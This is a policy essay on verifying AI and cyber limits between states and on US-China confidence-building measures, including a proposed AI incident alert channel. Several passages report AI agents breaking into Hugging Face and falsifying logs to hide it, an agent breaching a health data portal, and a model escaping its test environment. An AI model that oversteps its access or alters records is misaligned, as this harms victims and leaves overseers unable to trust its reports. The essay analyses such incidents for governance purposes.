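The simplest way to look for undeclared models would be for inspectors to record AI chips as they leave the factory and check that none go to a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for the data centres themselves, which a country can hide or split into many small sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one proposed hiding place and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easy such sites would be to detect.

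A country may not need many chips to build an AI system that exceeds a limit on hacking ability. Baker and colleagues leave small AI projects out of their verification plan, partly because monitoring them could mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. By their figures, 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, a widely used type of AI chip.

Suppose a country downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters and trains it on a billion tokens of hacking exercises. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so this would take 180 billion billion calculations. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could finish in a little over five days. Two thousand chips running for two months, which is near the bottom of what Baker and colleagues count as large, would do more than 20,000 times as many calculations. Power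 meters used to detect large projects would not detect the small one.

A small model built only for hacking might escape detection in the same way. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. That comparison uses general tests, so the gap in hacking ability may differ.

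A country could also get around the limit through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's solutions. If the stronger model belonged to a foreign company that sells access to it, the country would never have trained or owned a large model. Inspectors who counted its chips would see only the final stage of training, which takes little compute.

Shortcuts such as attack training and distillation add an uncertain amount of hacking skill. In OpenAI's experiments, both added little. A weak model would probably stay weak, but a good general model just below the agreed level might need only a small improvement to reach it.

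Open-weight models are a bigger problem. If the agreed limit on hacking ability is below what the best of them can do, any country can break the promise by downloading one. The limit has to be higher than that, and the two countries would have to keep raising it, because open-weight models have recently been only months behind the leading models at hacking.

### Cheaper use and better algorithms

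AI models are also rapidly becoming cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, answering a question on a hard science test at 75% accuracy cost 30 cents. Within 18 months, that had fallen to 0.04 cents.

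The thirteenfold yearly fall is in the cost of using a model, so it does not show that the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model also falls thirteenfold each year. The fall still matters for an agreement that exempts small clusters. If it came entirely from models needing less computing, 100 exempt chips could do as much hacking two years from now as 16,900 can today. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, so the real increase would be smaller.

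The estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, so the rate for hacking may differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 24-fold on one mathematics test and three-fold on another.

Limiting the connections between chips has the same weakness, because the restricted chips could still run a hacking model. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that run a finished model mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections only within small groups of chips, which would make large training runs inefficient. Scher and Thiergart thought this restriction could be ready in less than a year.

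Better algorithms could also reduce the computing needed for training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt to AI development would have to cover algorithms and data as well as chips, because progress in one can offset limits on another. It lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including search warrants and reviews of training code, though some are not ready to use. Algorithms are as easy to hide as exploits, so inspectors would again depend on informants and intelligence.

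### What nuclear inspectors learned

For decades, nuclear inspectors had the same problem. They concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection, which persuaded governments to give inspectors more information and wider access. National intelligence agencies now tip inspectors off about suspicious sites. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of the nuclear verification systems, which caught every known attempt at a serious violation.

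There were at most a few such attempts. Even if inspectors caught three out of three, their true detection rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Any undiscovered cheating would also be missing from the record.

Some of the experience with nuclear verification carries over to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so countries could conceivably agree to declare their data centres. Every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, and Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could quickly expand after a crisis.

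The measurements used in arms control carry over less well to AI. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty identified banned missiles by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that trained experts can check such a measurement against an objective standard, and that AI has no equivalent. The heat from a chip, for example, doesn't reveal whether it is running a weather forecast or writing an exploit.

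### Are large data centres an advantage?

People who are more hopeful reply that verifying AI is still much easier than verifying cyber weapons. One person can write an exploit on a laptop, whereas a leading AI model needs thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of staff. Baker and colleagues argue that computing power is the best thing to count because, unlike data and algorithms, AI chips have few other uses and take up a lot of space. Even a country hiding a data centre underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and the company's staff could reveal it.

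This is a good argument about the most capable models. A country that wants to train the world's best hacking model will probably need a large project, which inspectors have a real chance of finding.

The advantage largely disappears once training ends. The 140-gigabyte model in the earlier example would fit on a memory card, as an exploit would, and its owner could run it on a few chips in an ordinary office. Its use might also go unnoticed, since cyber operations are one of two important uses of advanced AI that Scher and Thiergart say outsiders may struggle to detect.

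Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably cannot hold back a particular capability forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They want inspectors to watch the most advanced models so that governments can understand a new capability and prepare defences before it spreads. For hacking, the recent lag of open-weight models behind the most advanced ones suggests that defenders would have months rather than years to prepare.

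Keeping the finished model inside monitored data centres might give inspectors more time. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting its parameters so that only chips with built-in monitoring could read them, which might let inspectors account for even small uses. This would require secure chips that nobody has built yet, and it would not help with a model whose parameters were already public.

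## Building confidence between states without verification

Rival governments that cannot inspect each other's exploits or AI models can still try to avoid fighting by mistake. When malware shuts down a power station, the victim's leaders may have only hours to decide whether a rival did it and if so, whether it was deliberate. Confidence-building measures such as hotlines can help them decide.

*Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) describes four ways these measures reassure a rival. They make military activity more visible, limit activity that looks threatening, give leaders a way to talk in a crisis, and make behaviour predictable enough that a departure from routine serves as a warning.

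The benchmark for confidence-building measures is the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed in 1975. Signatories were expected to give at least 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops within 250 kilometres of a border, and could exchange observers. By 2011, the notice period was 42 days, the threshold was 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and states exchanged details of their units, equipment and budgets every year.

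Rivals could check much of this for themselves, because 25,000 soldiers are hard to hide from satellites. Borghard and Lonergan cite the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin, who observed that cyberspace has no equivalent of a large troop movement because cyber forces can deploy for an attack with few visible signs. A state can announce a cyber exercise, but its rivals cannot tell whether it is holding one it has not announced.

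| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Whether the other side answers, and what it wants its rival to believe | Whether the answer is true |
| Advance notice of an exercise | That the announced activity was planned | Whether an attack is hidden behind it |
| Published doctrine | How a government says it will use its tools | Which tools it has, or what its secret orders are |
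| Contact list | Whom to call, and whether they reply | Whether that person knows what the intelligence agencies are doing |
| Exchanges between experts | How the other side's specialists understand terms and risks | What their government has told them to keep secret |
| Joint exercise | Whether two teams can follow the same procedure | Skills that a team chose not to use |

Published doctrine can also alarm a rival. In 2018 the US Defense Department announced that it would "defend forward", which meant disrupting attackers at their source, including in foreign networks. This made American behaviour more predictable, but it also gave other governments reason to expect American operators in systems outside the United States.

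### The line between Washington and Moscow

In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three channels for communicating about cyber threats. The two countries' computer emergency response teams would exchange technical details of malware that seemed to come from the other's territory. Officials could send formal questions and notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which had handled messages about missile launches since the 1980s. A direct telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The presidents also created a working group, but the United States suspended it in 2014 after Russia seized Crimea.

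The best-known use of the link between the nuclear centres came in autumn 2016, when Russian hackers were interfering in the US presidential election and Obama told Putin that the laws of armed conflict apply to cyberspace. Borghard and Lonergan call the effect uncertain. A US official disclosed in February 2018 that Russians had got into a small number of state election systems, but it was not known whether they did so before or after the message.

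The equipment worked, but the Russian operation was deliberate, so there was no misunderstanding to clear up. Borghard and Lonergan's history suggests that such measures help most when both sides think an accident could start a war and badly want to avoid one. During the Cold War, some officials feared that a state could use an announced exercise to disguise a surprise attack, but the shared fear of nuclear war outweighed that worry, and governments became more open. A government that expects to get away with an intrusion has much less reason to be open about it.

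Governments also tend to break off contact just when they need it. The US and Chinese militaries have had an agreement since 1998 to meet about safety at sea and in the air. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that the meetings stopped in August 2022, after then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024. During that gap, in February 2023, Chinese officials refused to take American calls about a suspected spy balloon.

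The scholar Carla Freeman says the calls go unanswered because nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*). The militaries are talking again, and held a crisis communication meeting in Washington in early November and maritime talks in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). It is still unknown whether either side would answer a call in the next crisis.

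### Measures for many states

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) grew out of the Helsinki conference and has 57 members, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine. It adopted 11 cyber measures in 2013 and expanded the list to 16 in 2016, all of them voluntary. Members share their views of threats, publish strategies, compare terminology, name contact points, and can ask for consultations if they fear a misunderstanding. The additions include protected communication channels and the reporting of software flaws.

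The OSCE tests whether its contacts reply to check that the list is up to date. But a contact list can't stop a government that intends to attack, and the OSCE's measures did not prevent Russian attacks on another member, Ukraine. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded, an attack disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

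The United Nations has moved more slowly. Borghard and Lonergan recount that its first group of government experts on the subject failed to agree on a report. A later group produced the first set of UN cyber measures, and the groups that finished in 2013 and 2015 added to them. In 2017 the talks collapsed over how international law applies to self-defence and countermeasures in cyberspace.

A working group open to all UN member states then created a global directory of contact points, which opened in May 2024. More than 100 states had joined by the end of that year. A state can list a diplomatic contact, a technical one, or both. UN staff send test messages to see who answers.

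Under UN guidance from 2021, a state that reports malicious activity coming from another country is not thereby accusing that country's government, and a government that acknowledges the report is not thereby agreeing with it. This makes it easier for governments to reply, but it also means a prompt reply is not evidence of innocence.

In July 2025 the working group adopted its final report by consensus and agreed to replace itself with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. The Mechanism will have yearly plenary sessions, two thematic groups (one on helping states build up their defences) and a review conference every five years. It will keep the directory and a list of eight voluntary measures. Its members also decide by consensus, so Russia, China and the United States can each block any move towards inspections. The main advantage of a permanent body is that governments no longer have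 to negotiate a new mandate every few years before they can talk.

### The 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets

States can also make promises about conduct, as Pleil and colleagues recommend after concluding that limits on tools cannot be verified. Victims can observe conduct, at least when they notice an attack. A pledge between the United States and China in September 2015 is a good test of how much such promises achieve.

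Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, and set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline for requests that got stuck. The pledge did not cover spying for national security, so it would not have prohibited another theft like the recent one in which Chinese hackers took the personnel records of more than 21 million people from the US government.

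Early evidence was mixed. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that it had seen hackers linked to the Chinese government try to break into American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement. Another security company, FireEye, examined 262 intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China, and reported in June 2016 that the number of active intrusions had dropped by about 90% in two years.

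The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye gave several possible reasons. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over their hackers. Security companies had exposed Chinese operations in detail, and in May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. The United States had also threatened sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. The pledge may have contributed to the decline, or Xi may have already decided to make the change before he gave the pledge.

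Detected intrusions can also fall faster than actual ones. Suppose hackers carry out 100 intrusions a year and investigators detect half of them. If the hackers then become more careful, carrying out 50 intrusions of which investigators detect only a tenth, detections fall by 90%, from 50 to five, while actual intrusions fall by half. FireEye itself thought that Chinese operations had become fewer but also more focused and harder to detect. Some work was also moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers had a reputation for greater skill.

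By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. That December, prosecutors charged two men with a long campaign against technology companies and their service providers, and said they had worked with the ministry. China denied the accusations. Even with perfect detection, the two governments could have disagreed about whether a particular theft broke the pledge, because under its wording the answer depends on the theft's purpose. An investigator who sees a jet engine design leave the victim's network cannot see whether an air force or an aircraft company opens it afterwards.

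The pledge passed part of the test because outsiders could measure whether the behaviour it covered was becoming more or less common, which nobody can do for a secret stock of exploits. They could not establish why the behaviour had changed, so it was hard to predict whether the improvement would last. The improvement also provided no evidence that China had become less able to attack.

### Showing that a state took no part

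The value of a promise about conduct depends on how well states can determine who broke it. Governments usually try to prove who carried out an attack, but Reinhold and Reuter have proposed a system that would help a wrongly accused state show that it was not involved. The system would use equipment that many networks already have for security.

Suppose someone attacks a hospital in country B at 14:05, and investigators trace the connection to an address used by a military cyber unit in country A. If A has been recording traffic at the edge of the unit's network, it can hand over the record for that afternoon. The record only needs to list which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, not the contents. A can therefore answer the accusation without opening its whole network to inspectors, which no government would accept.

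A would also have to show that it had not edited the record. It could deposit a hash of its traffic with a neutral organisation at the end of each hour, much as the warhead scheme uses commitments. If the record for 14:00 to 15:00 shows no connection to the hospital and matches the hash deposited that day, A did not delete a connection after hearing the accusation.

A matching record is good evidence that the attack did not come through that network, but much weaker evidence that A was not involved. A's operators could have used an unrecorded line, a contractor's office, a rented server abroad, or a USB stick. Unless B trusted whoever ran the recorder, B also could not rule out that A's operators had switched it off or fed it false data before the hash was made.

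The formula for a clean search applies here too. If a guilty A would have used the recorded network only 30% of the time, a clean record raises the probability of its innocence from 50% to 59%. If A is known to route attacks through other countries, a clean record raises that probability by even less. The system is most useful when a third party has tried to frame A by imitating an attack from that unit, which is also when a mistaken retaliation would be most dangerous.

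A state has to start keeping records before anyone accuses it, and continue even while carrying out its own attacks. A government with an active hacking programme might reasonably worry that the records would one day be used to prove its guilt. Answering one accusation would also make it hard to refuse to answer the next.

### An alert channel for AI

In September 2026 the United States and China extended this kind of diplomacy to AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, days before Xi visited the White House. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He told Axios that the talks also covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for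 cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*).

This was the first dialogue under the new arrangement. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described it as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, but according to *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, the two governments had already held one in Geneva in May 2024.

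After the summit, the United States and China both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The two announcements, set side by side in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese one uses "AI". Yet the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the American term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Governments that could not publish the same name for the technology may also find it hard to agree on what counts as an incident.

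The channel depends on what AI companies tell their governments. Bessent told Axios that the US government's reviews of new models were voluntary and that the people at the laboratories "have to accept responsibility", though the administration kept the right to intervene if a company went ahead despite safety concerns. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gave companies 15 days to file most such reports, which would be far too slow for a warning about an attack in progress.

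In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the speech gave no starting date for the alert channel and did not explain how anyone would handle an alert. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement named the staff who would run the channel.

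Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as later telling CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also as limiting the rule to "major" operations. China's state news agency reported more vaguely that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

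Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In September, Trump had still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". These accounts of Shenzhen describe what the presidents told each other, but they do not mention a session of the expert dialogue or a working alert channel.

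Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the September arrangements by the standards of the 2018 study, which she co-wrote under the name Borghard. She notes that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification, would not slow either country's AI work, and would not change the balance of power. She therefore treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. That description is fair, and by that standard the channel would be worth having if it stopped one accident from becoming a conflict.

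At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that governments start with small bans that every country could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead begun with the alerts, which are the easiest part for rivals to accept because nobody has to open a data centre to inspectors.

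### Keeping a human in charge of cyberattacks

A group of American and Chinese experts, convened since 2019 by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, made more detailed proposals. The Straits Times describes papers by two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University.

Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An AI system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under somebody else's control, and the country under attack would struggle to distinguish any of these from a deliberately ordered attack.

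Jiang wants explicit red lines to stop AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack the systems that control them, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also asks for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy.

A definition of human control would help with the confusion after Shenzhen. If an officer approves a list of 500 targets on Monday and an AI system attacks them over the following week, one government might call that human control and the other might not. But even with a perfect definition, a victim could not check whether the attacker had followed it, because the same program running the same commands leaves the same traces whether or not a person approved each step. Evidence of approval would be in the attacker's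 own records. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding.

The red lines might still change what a country does inside its own forces. A military that accepts Sisson's rule has to build an approval step into its systems, train officers to use it and decide who can give approval. A rival cannot verify any of this, but the step would reduce the risk of an accident anyway. An honest state that keeps the step while its rival cheats loses little, except perhaps some speed, unlike a state that keeps a promise not to own exploits.

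Jiang's hotline would have to be fast, because automated defences on one side might react to suspicious activity, and the other side's systems might treat the reaction as an attack before anyone could call. If Freeman is right that a Chinese reply may take days, an attack like GPT-6.2 Astra's on AISI's hardest range, which usually took less than a day, could be over before China replied. Giving officials the authority to send a short holding message, such as "this was not ordered and we are investigating", would help more than a better telephone line.

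Neither China nor the United States has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's foreign ministry already handles AI in its arms control department, while in the United States several agencies share responsibility for it. The American agencies may therefore have to agree on which of them would be the point of contact.

### Which incidents would trigger a notice

Experts have suggested different thresholds. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, for example from an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

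Applying Triolo's and Chan's suggestions to some incidents of 2026 and to Chan's hospital shows how much the choice matters.

| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health data portal | No, because Australia is not a party | Unclear |
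| Kimi, a Chinese model, sends sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic | Probably not, since nobody broke in | Unclear |
| An AI agent accidentally shuts down a hospital in China or the United States | Yes | Yes |

A low threshold would produce many notices. If only one in a million of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for incidents had met a loose definition, that company alone would have generated 481 notices. Officials would soon stop reading them carefully, and each notice might reveal something about a laboratory's research or an unpatched flaw. A high threshold would avoid these problems but leave out the small intrusions that a nervous victim could mistake for attack preparations.

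Neither scheme works well for open-weight models. Bessent told Axios that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their open models were. He also complained that anyone in the world could import them without guardrails. If someone in a third country runs a downloaded Chinese model and it attacks an American bank, the Chinese developer has no record of the run, so Beijing could honestly say that it had nothing to report.

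### False notices and missing ones

A notice reaches the other government only if the company discovers the incident and tells its own government, which then decides to pass the news on. If these steps happened 80%, 80% and 60% of the time (invented figures), the other government would hear about roughly 38% of incidents. If it thought there was a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given month, hearing nothing that month would lower its estimate only to about 13%.

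A company that doesn't report an incident may simply have overlooked it, as Anthropic did at first. According to VOA, Reuters reported that the agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a company's own models have altered its records, it may sincerely give its government a wrong account.

The receiving country is most likely to notice a missing report when the incident has a victim there. If Hugging Face, which caught the intrusion itself, had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have traced the attack and asked why nobody had reported it. An incident inside a laboratory, such as a model escaping its test environment without doing damage elsewhere, has no foreign victim, so probably only spies or a whistleblower would reveal it.

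A false notice could be more dangerous than a missing one. A state that had deliberately attacked a rival's power grid could report that one of its AI agents had malfunctioned. The rival could check whether the attack stopped and whether the agent took aimless steps that suggested a malfunction, but a careful attacker could arrange both. The rival could also ask for the agent's instructions and logs, which would be more convincing if the laboratory had deposited hashes of them as the agent worked. The attacker would then have to prepare its false story before the attack, though a government planning a major operation might well do so.

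The sender can make a notice of an accident more believable by taking a step against its own interests, such as shutting down the model involved or helping to restore the victim's systems. A deliberate attacker could do the same, but would give up some of what the attack was meant to achieve.

Over several years, the two governments could learn how reliable each other's notices are. If American defenders traced ten serious incidents to Chinese models and Beijing had reported eight of them unprompted, Washington could estimate a reporting rate of 80%, although ten cases would leave a wide margin of error. The estimate would apply only to the kind of incident that defenders can trace and would not cover accidents that stay inside a laboratory. A government could also report every small accident faithfully to build trust before a deliberate attack.
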